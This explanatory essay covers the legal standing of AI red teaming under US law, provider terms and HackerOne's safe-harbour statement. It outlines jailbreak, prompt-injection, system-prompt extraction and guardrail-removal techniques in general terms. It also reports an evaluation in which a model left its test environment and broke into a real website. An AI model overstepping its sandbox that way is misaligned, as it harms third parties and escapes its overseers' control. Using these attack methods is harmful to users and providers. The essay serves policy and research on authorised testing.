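# Authorising AI red teaming: what a shared legal standard can and cannot do

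## What makes a test of an AI system authorised?

AI red teaming means testing an AI system as an adversary would, to find harmful or unintended behaviour. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or hide instructions in a web page to see whether an AI agent follows them. OpenAI defines it as a structured process of probing for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats".

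The term "red team" comes from computer security, where it means a group that an organisation has authorised to attack its own systems. AI researchers then used it more broadly, for testing that looks for many more kinds of flaw and, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), for testers who may or may not have the owner's consent.

Commissioned testers work for the system's owner, as staff or under contract. Invited testers apply to a programme, and the company admits them. The rest are outsiders, who open an ordinary account and test a released product unasked. Nearly all the difficulty about authorisation concerns the outsiders, and they are hard to do without. Longpre and colleagues argue that a company's own safety team may be too small and too uniform to anticipate what millions of users will run into, and that auditors picked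 by the company have a conflict of interest. They credit outside researchers with finding, among other things, that safeguards fail in languages with little training text and that customers can remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

Outside testers can also lose access and money because of what they find. Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper, showed that the image generator Midjourney had what he called a visual plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. According to Longpre and colleagues, such suspensions, with no refunds, soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again.

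### Why an ordinary red-team prompt breaks the rules

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a public chatbot will give dangerous medical advice. She poses as a patient with diabetes, claims that her doctor has already agreed that she can stop taking insulin, and presses the chatbot to tell her the same. She will never act on the answer. She uses her own account and does not access anyone else's data.

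That account came with a contract. Terms of service are the legal rules a company sets for its users, and people usually accept them without signing anything: under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), an individual agrees simply by using the service. Alongside them stands a usage policy, the provider's list of forbidden uses. Because the terms require users to follow the list, a forbidden prompt is a breach of contract, and the company can respond by closing the account or going to court. (US anti-hacking and copyright law may give it further claims.)

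The lists allow the researcher to do little. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the version in force since 20 November, forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Her insulin prompt is probably both. OpenAI allows model evaluation and benchmarking in a passage about training rival models, so asking the chatbot five hundred plain medical questions and scoring the answers seems acceptable. It is unclear where evaluation becomes safety testing.

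Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass the product's guardrails "without prior authorization", for instance by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. Anthropic separately forbids creating false medical information. Read literally, these rules mean that a researcher without authorisation commits one breach by instructing the model to produce false medical information and a second if the model produces it.

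Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans manipulating a model to make it violate Google's policies. It says Google may make exceptions on scientific or educational grounds but gives no procedure for getting one.

These three providers are not unusual. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, and these rules often covered breaking through guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that research on how easily guardrails break would be prohibited, whether or not anyone calls it red teaming. They did not interview researchers or ask the companies how they apply their rules, so the finding is about the wording of the terms.

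The wording makes some sense because a person who wants harmful instructions and a researcher testing whether the chatbot will supply them can send the same message. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse, including attempts to get past safety protections, but both have little to judge by besides the message itself. Longpre and colleagues, who want more freedom for researchers, concede that the main obstacle is telling researchers from people seeking harmful instructions at low cost.

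So companies keep the rule broad and apply it with discretion. Anthropic may warn a user, slow the account down, suspend it or close it if the company suspects a breach. OpenAI offers an appeal. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues thought OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely, but they also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so it is impossible to judge how often this happened.

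### The four parts of an authorised scope

An owner can lift its own prohibition by giving permission. The permission is useful only if the tester knows its authorised scope: which systems she may test, what she may do to them, for what purpose, and how she must report what she finds.

Authorisation depends first on which system is being tested. A researcher may test a chatbot on the model company's own website, or inside a pharmacy's app that runs on the same model. The model company's permission does not count as the pharmacy's. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers systems that the company owns, operates or controls, but not those of its contractors, even under an Anthropic web address. Authorisation can also be limited to a single model. OpenAI's bounty for biological risks set a date after which only GPT-5.6 counted, so the same test on an older model would then have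 fallen outside its scope.

Conduct covers the tester's methods and, for AI, the kind of flaw she is looking for. Typing messages into her own account is mild. It is worse to run a script that sends enough messages to slow the service, or to use a flaw to read real patients' conversations. Anthropic's disclosure policy prohibits both and asks testers to do no more than is needed to prove that a flaw exists.

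In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that accepts, for example, reports of hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block, are out of scope. But OpenAI may reward a report, case by case, if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. OpenAI could decide either way on the insulin test, and the researcher would learn the decision only after running the test and submitting the result.

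Purpose distinguishes people whose conduct looks the same. One person collects a chatbot's bad advice so that the company can fix it, another sells the prompt that produced it, and a third demands money to keep quiet. To be protected, a tester must usually act in good faith, a standard that covers both her purpose and the care she takes. HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other organisations, treats research as good faith if the tester accesses a system solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses what she learns mainly to make such systems safer. Anthropic's wording is stricter in one respect, because it requires the tester's sole purpose to be finding a vulnerability and reporting it to Anthropic. Read literally, that might be a problem for a researcher who also wants to publish, although Anthropic adds that it supports researchers'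 right to do so.

Finally, reporting covers whom she tells, how soon, and how much she makes public. At a minimum she sends the company a transcript that lets its staff reproduce the answer. Longpre and colleagues give ninety days as the usual period for keeping a vulnerability confidential. Anthropic sets no fixed period and asks testers to wait for its written notice.

The insulin prompt may well work on several companies' chatbots. If it does, Anthropic asks the tester to report it to each company separately, and promises never to restrict what the tester tells the others. This matters if Longpre and Appel (2025) are right, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, that many researchers who find a flaw report it to nobody, or to only one developer when several are affected, though they give no count.

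A test has to satisfy all four parts to be authorised. A researcher who tests a permitted system carefully and with good intentions, but posts the working prompt on social media the same evening, has probably gone outside the scope.

### Contract, invitation, public statement

Owners give this permission in three ways, which differ mostly in who can get it and what the tester signs away in return.

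A contract is the most precise form of authorisation. SC Media's October 2026 commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists the clauses that security teams already know how to write. These cover the targets, excluded systems, login credentials, conditions for stopping, the duty to notify the customer if the tester comes across live data, and the retention and destruction of evidence.

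OpenAI similarly recruits a standing network of outside experts. It chooses the members, pays them for their time, requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement and decides who does which work. Some may give as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Such testers have little reason to fear the owner, but the owner has a large say in what the public learns. OpenAI says it has published many of its red-teaming findings. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* reports that lawyers at the RSAC 2026 security conference advised companies to consult counsel before testing starts if they want to shield the results from a later lawsuit.

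A contract also cannot give permission on behalf of anyone who is not a party to it. The SC Media commentary describes an evaluation for OpenAI in which the test environment should have been sealed off but could reach the internet. The target's invented name happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real site, whose owner had not authorised any testing.

Testing by invitation requires less negotiation but about the same secrecy. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the safeguards in place. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. It judges success on a set of biological questions that it supplies, so it pays nothing for getting the model to give bad insulin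 advice. Participants may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

Help with access does not amount to permission either. Anthropic gives selected safety researchers $1,000 in credits but, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), does not exempt them from the usage policy. The page offers red teamers two alternatives. Those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval, after which Anthropic labels the account. Everyone else can apply to the jailbreak bounty. A researcher who studies medical advice and knows nobody at the company fits neither route.

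Her remaining option is a standing public statement, in which an owner publishes its conditions and anyone who meets them has permission to test without asking. The statement is usually part of a vulnerability disclosure programme, which provides a public channel and rules for reporting flaws but promises no payment, or a bug bounty, which pays for the reports it accepts. The most important clause for the tester is the safe harbour, a promise not to pursue anyone whose conduct meets the conditions.

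Longpre and colleagues argue that AI companies should make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue, to treat the testing as authorised, and to waive any terms of use that would forbid it. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend or restrict a tester's account for good-faith research, with an appeals process and the reinstatement of accounts closed by mistake. The second promise is needed because a company that has promised not to sue can still lock a researcher out, which is probably the more immediate threat to someone whose work depends on the account.

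Anthropic's disclosure policy is a good example of a public statement and also illustrates the gap. It sets out all four parts of scope and offers a legal safe harbour, with Anthropic as the sole judge of good faith, but makes no promise about accounts. It also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The safe harbour can therefore protect someone who finds a hole in the chatbot's website, but not someone who finds that the chatbot tells diabetics to stop their insulin. Anthropic welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks and other safety problems, but it does not authorise the testing that finds them.

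Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), co-written by several of the people behind the 2024 proposal, described this as the general pattern. Conventional security research had company safe harbours, established disclosure practices and a US Justice Department policy against charging good-faith researchers. AI safety research had nothing comparable, and none of the seven developers reviewed in the paper offered comprehensive protection.

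A shared protocol is an attempt to standardise the public statement by having many organisations adopt the same authorisation text, so that a tester gets the same promises from each. The main one is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) launched in January. In other proposals, Longpre and Appel, presenting the work of 34 authors, offer legal language for developers to copy. Davidson and colleagues want a standard "Research Use" addendum to providers' terms, with ethical oversight as a condition.

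HackerOne likens its approach to Creative Commons, the ready-made copyright licences that people recognise without reading them afresh each time. The comparison has a limit that HackerOne itself states, which is that an organisation's adoption of the text does not change which systems its programme covers. (Permission to test an AI system is also separate from permission to use an AI model as a hacking tool against other systems, for which Anthropic, for instance, runs its own Cyber Verification Program.)

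The value of such a text to the insulin researcher depends on whether a common standard reduces the obstacles that keep people like her from testing and reporting, and on what happens when two organisations adopt the same wording but interpret "good faith" differently.

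## What legal risk does a tester run without permission?

Under US law, the insulin researcher runs a clear but usually small risk of a contract claim. She probably runs little risk under the anti-hacking and copyright laws, which carry heavier penalties. Her position gets worse if she carries on after the company has told her to stop, reaches data that belongs to other people, or produces material that is illegal in itself. (Other countries have their own laws, which can apply to the same test.)

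A company can sue a tester, and a court can then order her to pay money or to stop what she is doing. Only a government can bring criminal charges, which can lead to a fine or prison. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, point out that US courts have decided few cases about computer security research. Anyone applying the law to AI testing therefore has to reason mostly from disputes about other things, such as scraping websites or sharing passwords.

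### Access without authorisation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the federal anti-hacking law. Its broadest provision makes it unlawful to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and thereby obtain information. The provision covers almost any computer, and violations can lead to criminal charges and civil suits. Roughly, people act without authorisation if they have no right to use the computer at all, and exceed authorised access if they may use it but enter a part that is off limits to them.

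Until 2021, courts in different regions disagreed about whether people broke the anti-hacking law by using valid access for a forbidden purpose. On the broad reading, a researcher with an ordinary chatbot account could have broken it by running a test that the terms prohibit. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Under the ruling, as the law firm Ropes & Gray summarises it in *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from off-limits areas of a computer, such as restricted files, folders or databases, but not by accessing permitted information for an improper purpose.

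This helps the insulin researcher considerably. She has her own account and receives answers the chatbot would give to anyone who typed the same words. Her purpose breaks the provider's rules, but since *Van Buren* a bad purpose is not enough to violate the CFAA. Park and Albert conclude that a researcher does not violate the CFAA if everything she accesses is either public or open to valid credentials issued to her. They also think contract terms alone are unlikely to make her access unauthorised.

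Now suppose one of her prompts makes the chatbot return other patients' conversations. Those look much more like the restricted files in *Van Buren*, and it may not help her that she reached them by typing English instead of stealing a password. Park and Albert cite cases in which people faced CFAA liability over material that was technically accessible, such as a server misconfigured to obey commands from anyone.

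The chatbot's system prompt is harder to classify. An operator places this hidden text before the user's message to steer the model, but the chatbot may display it to a customer who asks cleverly. It is unclear whether a court would treat the text as off-limits or as one more answer from a service the tester may use.

A cease-and-desist letter from the company can increase a tester's legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. Continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was then unauthorised, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Some courts have since found that a breach of terms combined with such a letter can show a lack of authorisation. Park and Albert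 advise researchers who receive one to stop and, if possible, consult a lawyer.

An account suspension is a clearer sign that access has been revoked than a rule on a website, but a less clear one than a lawyer's letter. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban knows the company wants her out, although nobody has written to her. Park and Albert say that technical barriers, such as a block on her internet address, may or may not count as revoking access. She would have a better argument if the chatbot were open to everyone without a login, because the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that scraping publicly available data is not access without authorisation.

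Anyone who sues under the CFAA must also plausibly claim at least $5,000 of harm. Some courts have counted the cost of investigating an intrusion towards that sum, while others have read *Van Buren* as limiting the sum to technical harm. On the narrower reading, a company would probably struggle to reach $5,000 over a few hundred prompts from one account.

### When an AI agent does the accessing

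In 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered a case about software that acts on a website for its user. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company, over an assistant in its Comet browser that could browse and buy things through a customer's password-protected Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon also alleged that this continued after several cease-and-desist notices.

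In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that it did not matter whether the customers had.

The Ninth Circuit reversed her injunction on 4 August without deciding whether anyone had given valid permission. A defendant must first "access" a computer, and the court held that the customer had done so and Perplexity had not, because "the CFAA contemplates access by a person". According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

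The ruling is better for companies that build agents than for people who test with them. If the user is the one who accesses the site, a tester who sends an agent to probe an online shop has accessed the shop herself, and whether she had authorisation depends on the older cases. The reasoning is also hard to apply when an agent leaves a sealed test environment, as one did when it broke into a real site during the OpenAI evaluation, because no user directed it there.

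The decision is narrow. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss. The court also left open the possibility that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing the site. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the case went back to the district court. According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the appeal.

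### The Justice Department's policy

In 2022 the Justice Department advised its attorneys not to prosecute people under the CFAA if they have done only good-faith security research. The policy takes its definition of good faith from a copyright exemption. The researcher must work in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of devices tested or of the people who use them. The policy does not protect people who act in bad faith and call it research.

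Park and Albert call the policy a positive step but say it offers limited reassurance because it does not bind courts. It also does not prevent civil suits, so a company can still sue a researcher whom the Department would not prosecute. Most states have their own computer-crime laws, which state prosecutors enforce.

The word "security" is a further problem for AI testers. HackerOne's chief legal officer has said that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that has campaigned for legal protection for AI researchers, says that testers also look for inaccuracy, discrimination, toxic language and fake intimate images, which is not necessarily a security or safety activity.

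The insulin researcher could argue that a chatbot endangers its users if it tells diabetics to stop their medicine, and I think that argument would convince most prosecutors.

 A researcher who measures whether the same chatbot suggests lower salaries to women would have a weaker case.

### Section 1201 and the exemption that the Copyright Office refused

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure, or digital lock, that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, including software. A person can violate this rule without infringing any copyright. Most courts also reject fair use, the copyright defence for purposes such as research and criticism, in Section 1201 cases. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, can grant temporary exemptions.

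In the round that began in 2023, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reported. Supporters then argued that it should cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly. The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024, mainly because it thought Section 1201 probably did not forbid the research.

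The US Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) sets out the reasoning technique by technique. To circumvent a measure is to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if a person normally has to apply information, a process or a treatment to gain access. A password check is the standard example, so hacking a login system could violate Section 1201.

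Researchers had described milder conduct, either opening a new account after a ban or using a colleague's. Both involve logging in with valid credentials, which most district courts have held is not circumvention, even if the person had no right to use them. The Office reached a similar view on rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A rate limit requires the user to hold back, not to supply anything. A researcher who adds delays between requests is closer to complying with the limit than to evading it. The Office also doubted that rotating internet addresses was circumvention, though it called the record on this thin.

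The Office divided guardrails into system prompts, filters that screen prompts and answers, and alignment training, which adjusts the model to behave as its makers intend. A nearly infinite variety of prompts will get through these guardrails, so none of them works like a lock. A jailbreak may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the Office saw no sign that the system processes it differently from any other prompt. If the company punishes the user for it, the company relies on its own reading of its terms.

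The closest case was the adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random text that a tester adds to a request the model would otherwise refuse, but the Office doubted that a suffix bypasses the model's training any more than a cleverly worded prompt does. It took a similar view of fine-tuning, or further training on a user's own data. One study in the record showed that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so the safeguards are unlikely to count as an effective control.

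The Office also found little evidence that Section 1201 had deterred anyone. Supporters of an exemption cited a study in which researchers limited their tests of Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, because they risked suspension. They also cited Midjourney's bans on Reid Southen. In both cases the obstacle was the company's control over accounts, and Southen opened two more accounts and finished his project. Other researchers had tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Bard without apparent trouble. This evidence gives good reason to doubt that an exemption would have solved the researchers' main problem. It is weaker evidence that nobody was deterred, because tests that researchers decided not to run would not appear in published studies.

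The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that commented on the request, agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits but not about system prompts. NTIA considers a jailbreak to be circumvention if it extracts a system prompt that the developer trained the model not to reveal, so it supported an exemption. The Office replied that an exemption could do harm by implying that other uses violate Section 1201 when they probably do not.

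NTIA also asked the Office to interpret the existing exemption for good-faith security research to cover some of this work. The Office declined, partly because nobody had requested that change through the proper process. It added that the exemption requires either a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's authorisation, so it would be of little use to someone testing a company's chatbot over the internet.

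The Office's view helps a researcher who receives a legal threat, but it is not an exemption, and the Office said it was not approving the conduct. A court could also disagree with the Office. Park and Albert cite a 2010 decision by a California federal court that treated unauthorised use of passwords as circumvention, and a 2007 decision by another that treated CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, as access controls. A tester who writes a script to solve CAPTCHAs and open accounts in bulk is therefore in a worse position than one who types jailbreaks by hand.

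Decrypting a model also carries legal risk, which may depend on the researcher's purpose. The security exemption may protect a researcher who decrypts an AI model stored on her own phone to look for security holes, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law thinks Section 1201 probably still forbids her from doing it to measure bias.

A new round began in 2026. According to the US Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which must go through the full process again. The security research exemption should therefore continue. The Office has grouped requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, and supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026. Its overview names only a repair class, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for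 an AI research exemption. The new exemptions will take effect in October 2027, and the 2024 refusal to exempt AI research stands until then.

### Contracts and secrets

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove against an outside tester. Courts are less likely to enforce take-it-or-leave-it terms than a non-disclosure agreement, and they generally will not hold people to terms without meaningful notice. A tester who has created an account will find it harder to argue that the terms do not bind her. New terms generally bind her only after the company has notified her of them, which could matter to people who joined ChatGPT before OpenAI's November rules.

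Park and Albert expect damages for a minor breach to be small, and think a company is more likely to disable the account than to sue. In rare cases it might sue at a loss, to deter others or to stop an embarrassing story. A bug bounty does not prevent a lawsuit unless the company has also promised not to take legal action. Borrowing a colleague's account can add a risk, because a person may occasionally be liable for encouraging someone else to break a contract.

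Trade-secret law protects confidential business information from misappropriation, and in AI testing the obvious candidate is the system prompt. An operator could argue that it spent months refining the prompt and kept it from competitors, and the tester could answer that the operator's own chatbot showed it to a customer. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 treats theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper ways to obtain a secret, but not reverse engineering. It is unclear which of these best describes coaxing a chatbot into repeating its instructions, especially if the terms of service forbid it. An invited tester who signs a non-disclosure agreement and then publishes the prompt is in a much weaker position.

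Publishing also risks defamation claims, which concern false statements that damage a reputation. The insulin researcher can reduce this risk by keeping her transcripts and claiming no more than they support.

### Output that is illegal to create

A good motive helps a researcher under most of these laws, at least with prosecutors, but it helps very little with sexual images of children. US federal law covers computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real child, and it makes no general exception for research. It offers a narrow defence to a person who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement. A researcher therefore cannot safely test whether an image generator blocks requests for such images by trying to make one, because she will possess the image if the filter fails.

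Dangerous text usually carries less legal risk for a tester. The federal law on bomb-making instructions, for example, punishes people who pass them on intending that someone will use them for a violent crime, or knowing that the recipient plans to. That does not describe a tester who sends the chatbot's answer to the company that runs it.

### Five tests compared

The table rates five tests run without permission by whether the tester's conduct could support a claim or charge. The ratings don't measure how likely anyone is to bring one.

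| Test | CFAA | Section 1201 | Contract | Trade secrets | Illegal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a chatbot for bad medical advice from her own account | Little risk, unless the company has told her to stop | Little risk | Clear risk | Little risk | Little risk |
| Repeating the test from a new account after a suspension | Unclear | Little risk | Clear risk | Little risk | Little risk |
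| Extracting a hidden system prompt | Unclear | Unclear | Clear risk | Unclear | Little risk |
| Using a flaw to read other users' conversations | Clear risk | Unclear | Clear risk | Unclear, if they contain business secrets | Little risk |
| Asking an image generator for sexual images of children | Little risk | Little risk | Clear risk | Little risk | Clear risk |

Permission from a system's owner can remove most of these risks for that system. Under the CFAA, permission makes the access authorised, so both a prosecutor and the company would lack an element they must prove. A promise not to sue, without permission, protects the tester less because it binds only the company that makes it. Permission works similarly under Section 1201, because circumvention means bypassing a measure without the copyright owner's authority. The owner can also waive its own terms and agree to the disclosure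 of its own secrets.

Permission protects a tester only if the person who gives it has the right to. Park and Albert say that courts have not clarified who must consent, and they advise researchers to check that they are dealing with the real owner and to keep a written copy of the permission. Under the CFAA, anyone harmed by unauthorised access can sue, not only the computer's owner. If a test of the pharmacy's app reaches a supplier's server, the supplier may also have a claim. No company can authorise a tester to create an image that it is a crime to possess.

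## What does the shared safe-harbour text promise?

An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* authorises good-faith research on its own AI systems. It sets aside its terms of service for that research, promises not to sue the tester or report her, and agrees to vouch for her if someone else sues. It does not promise to keep her account open. Several of the protections depend on her reporting what she did.

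The operative wording of the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor is a statement of about three hundred words. HackerOne drafted it for adopters to publish as their own, so "we" means the adopter and "you" means the tester. Suppose the company behind the insulin researcher's chatbot has published it.

### What the adopter commits to

In the opening sentence, the company says it considers good-faith AI research "authorized activity". This may be the most useful line for the researcher, because liability under both the CFAA and Section 1201 depends on whether the right person gave permission. Because HackerOne names neither statute, the line could also help under state or foreign computer-crime laws, although a court there would have to decide how much a company's declaration counts.

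The company then exempts the researcher's work from any restriction in its terms of service or usage policy that might interfere with it. This clause removes most of the risk of breach of contract, which was the clearest legal risk she faced without permission.

The exemption applies "on a limited basis", which HackerOne does not explain. The phrase probably means that the exemption covers the tester's research but not her other use of the account. Longpre and colleagues made this explicit in their 2024 draft, in which the company waives its rules "only for the limited purpose" of the tester's model research. Under HackerOne's wording, an adopter could argue that it lifted some rules and kept others, such as a cap on messages per hour. HackerOne's launch release refers to "limited exemptions", which fits either reading.

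The company also promises not to sue her over the research or report her for it. HackerOne does not say to whom, but presumably it means police and prosecutors. A prosecutor who hears about the test from someone else could still act, but would have to address the company's published statement that it had authorised the work.

The promise not to sue extends to "bypassing technological measures" that protect "the AI system in scope". That deals with Section 1201 if the adopter also owns the copyright in question. The Copyright Office already doubts that a typed jailbreak circumvents anything, so the clause matters more to a tester who writes a script to solve CAPTCHAs or decrypts a model file. The words "in scope" create a small difficulty, because the other commitments cover any AI system the adopter owns or controls. If a company owns a chatbot but has not listed it in its programme, the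 promise not to sue seems to protect the researcher, but the company could argue that it does not cover bypassing the chatbot's technological measures.

If another party takes legal action against the researcher, the company will "take steps to make known" that she was doing good-faith research, but only if she asks and the company has the information. HackerOne's older *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, written for conventional security research, has neither condition. A letter confirming that she had permission could be good evidence, but it doesn't pay for a lawyer or bind whoever is suing her. The company will also have little to confirm if it never heard about the test.

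The tester should contact the adopter before doing anything that might fall outside the definition of good-faith research or that the policy does not address. HackerOne sets no deadline for a reply and does not say what silence means, which could be an obstacle for a careful researcher. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and received no response.

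### What the tester has to do

The company can give permission to test only the AI systems that it owns or controls. If a pharmacy's app runs on another company's model, for example, the pharmacy's permission may not cover that model.

The tester must also report the research to the company "while this program is active". The Gold Standard has no reporting condition. It protects research that a tester conducts while the programme is active, if she makes a good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines. In the AI text, HackerOne dropped the guidelines requirement and added the reporting one. Dropping the guidelines requirement helps testers, because guidelines can be fussy. Anthropic, for example, requires participants in its public bug bounty to use a special email address and to add a header with their HackerOne name to every request. Under the Gold Standard, a company could cite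 a missing header as evidence that the tester had not tried to follow the rules. Under the AI text, it would have to show that the omission meant her research was not in good faith.

The reporting condition hurts testers when programmes close. Anthropic moved its vulnerability disclosure programme into its bug bounty and stopped accepting reports at the old address, though it continued to process reports it already had. If a company that had adopted the AI text closed its programme without a replacement, a tester halfway through a study would apparently lose the specific promises, because she could no longer report while the programme was active. HackerOne's text has no grace period, but companies can offer one. When GitLab (2026), which makes software for developers, tightened its bounty rules on denial-of-service attacks in January, it gave testers seven days to submit reports under the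 old policy.

She must carry out the research "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The word "designed" directs attention to her plan and precautions, so an accident should not disqualify her if she was careful. HackerOne gives examples of conduct that may fall short:

- withholding findings until the company pays;
- doing unnecessary damage to systems, or copying out sensitive data;
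- reverse engineering, training or otherwise duplicating an AI system to create a competing product.

Under the last condition, the tester must use the results "primarily" to promote the security or safety of the AI system or the people who use it. "Primarily" leaves room for other motives, such as a bounty or a publication. The Gold Standard requires a tester to access the system "solely" for research, but HackerOne left that stricter word out of this text.

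The AI text is narrower in another respect. Under the Gold Standard, research counts if it promotes the safety of the class of devices or services to which the tested one belongs. The AI text mentions only "the AI system" and its users. Suppose the insulin researcher tries her prompt on five chatbots to publish a comparison. The results might mainly improve the safety of chatbots in general, so an adopter could object that her research falls outside the narrower wording. She can answer that objection by reporting her findings to all five companies, since each can then fix its own product.

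HackerOne adds in its guide for programme owners that an adopter may not withdraw protection retroactively and should not decide alone what good faith means. Neither rule is in the statement the adopter publishes. HackerOne also makes each organisation responsible for its own programme guidelines, so a tester would find it hard to hold an adopter to the guide.

### Where the wording came from

Much of the language is older than AI red teaming. In 2018 Bugcrowd, another company that runs bug bounties, launched disclose.io, an open project that offers free policy templates. HackerOne credits it among the projects in which legal and security experts championed safe harbours. An organisation that adopts the standard disclose.io template declares that research is authorised under anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws, lifts its own terms "on a limited basis", and promises to speak up for the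 researcher if a third party sues. The main commitments in HackerOne's AI text have the same structure, and in places the same words. The disclose.io template also commits the organisation not to take legal action over accidental, good-faith violations of the policy, a protection that HackerOne left out.

HackerOne launched the Gold Standard in November 2022 so that testers would no longer have to read a different safe-harbour statement for every programme (HackerOne, 2022). An organisation that adopted it replaced its existing safe harbour with HackerOne's wording and received a badge for its page.

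The biggest change in 2026 was to the definition of research. The Gold Standard covers work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", and the AI text covers work on "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". A chatbot that tells diabetics to stop their insulin may have no security hole, but it has produced an unintended outcome. For organisations that adopt the AI text, HackerOne removed the doubt about the word "security" that the Justice Department's policy leaves open.

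HackerOne says its AI text is aligned with four documents. Two concern the copyright exemption that the Copyright Office refused. The others are the policy memo *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) and a 2025 paper on flaw reporting that Longpre and Appel presented. The memo begins with criticism of AI companies for implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the 2025 paper calls for protection from punitive account bans as well as lawsuits. HackerOne claims alignment only with the idea of extending safe harbour to AI research, and its text does not mention bans.

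### What the 2024 proposal had and the 2026 text lacks

Longpre and colleagues drafted their legal and technical safe harbours as ready-made commitments that a company could publish. The legal safe harbour resembles HackerOne's text, including its promises on circumvention and on legal action by third parties. They also listed the tester's duties, such as deleting any personal data she comes across and keeping a flaw confidential for an agreed period.

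The technical half of Longpre and colleagues' proposal covers suspensions, appeals and reinstatement, and HackerOne's text has no counterpart to it. In that half, they also wanted a company to promise that it would not limit research because it might be against the company's interests, and that it would run a research access programme with independent, timely review of proposals.

They sketched a way to protect researchers' accounts without giving every abuser an excuse. Before starting, the insulin researcher would fill in a form with her name, account key, institution, timetable and the sensitive topics she meant to test. If the company's systems later flagged her account, staff would look for the form and could suspend her if there wasn't one. If there was, they would check whether she belonged to a recognised research institution, whether the flagged prompts matched her plan, and whether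 she had broken the disclosure rules, for instance by publishing early. If they suspended her anyway, she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a decision in about thirty days.

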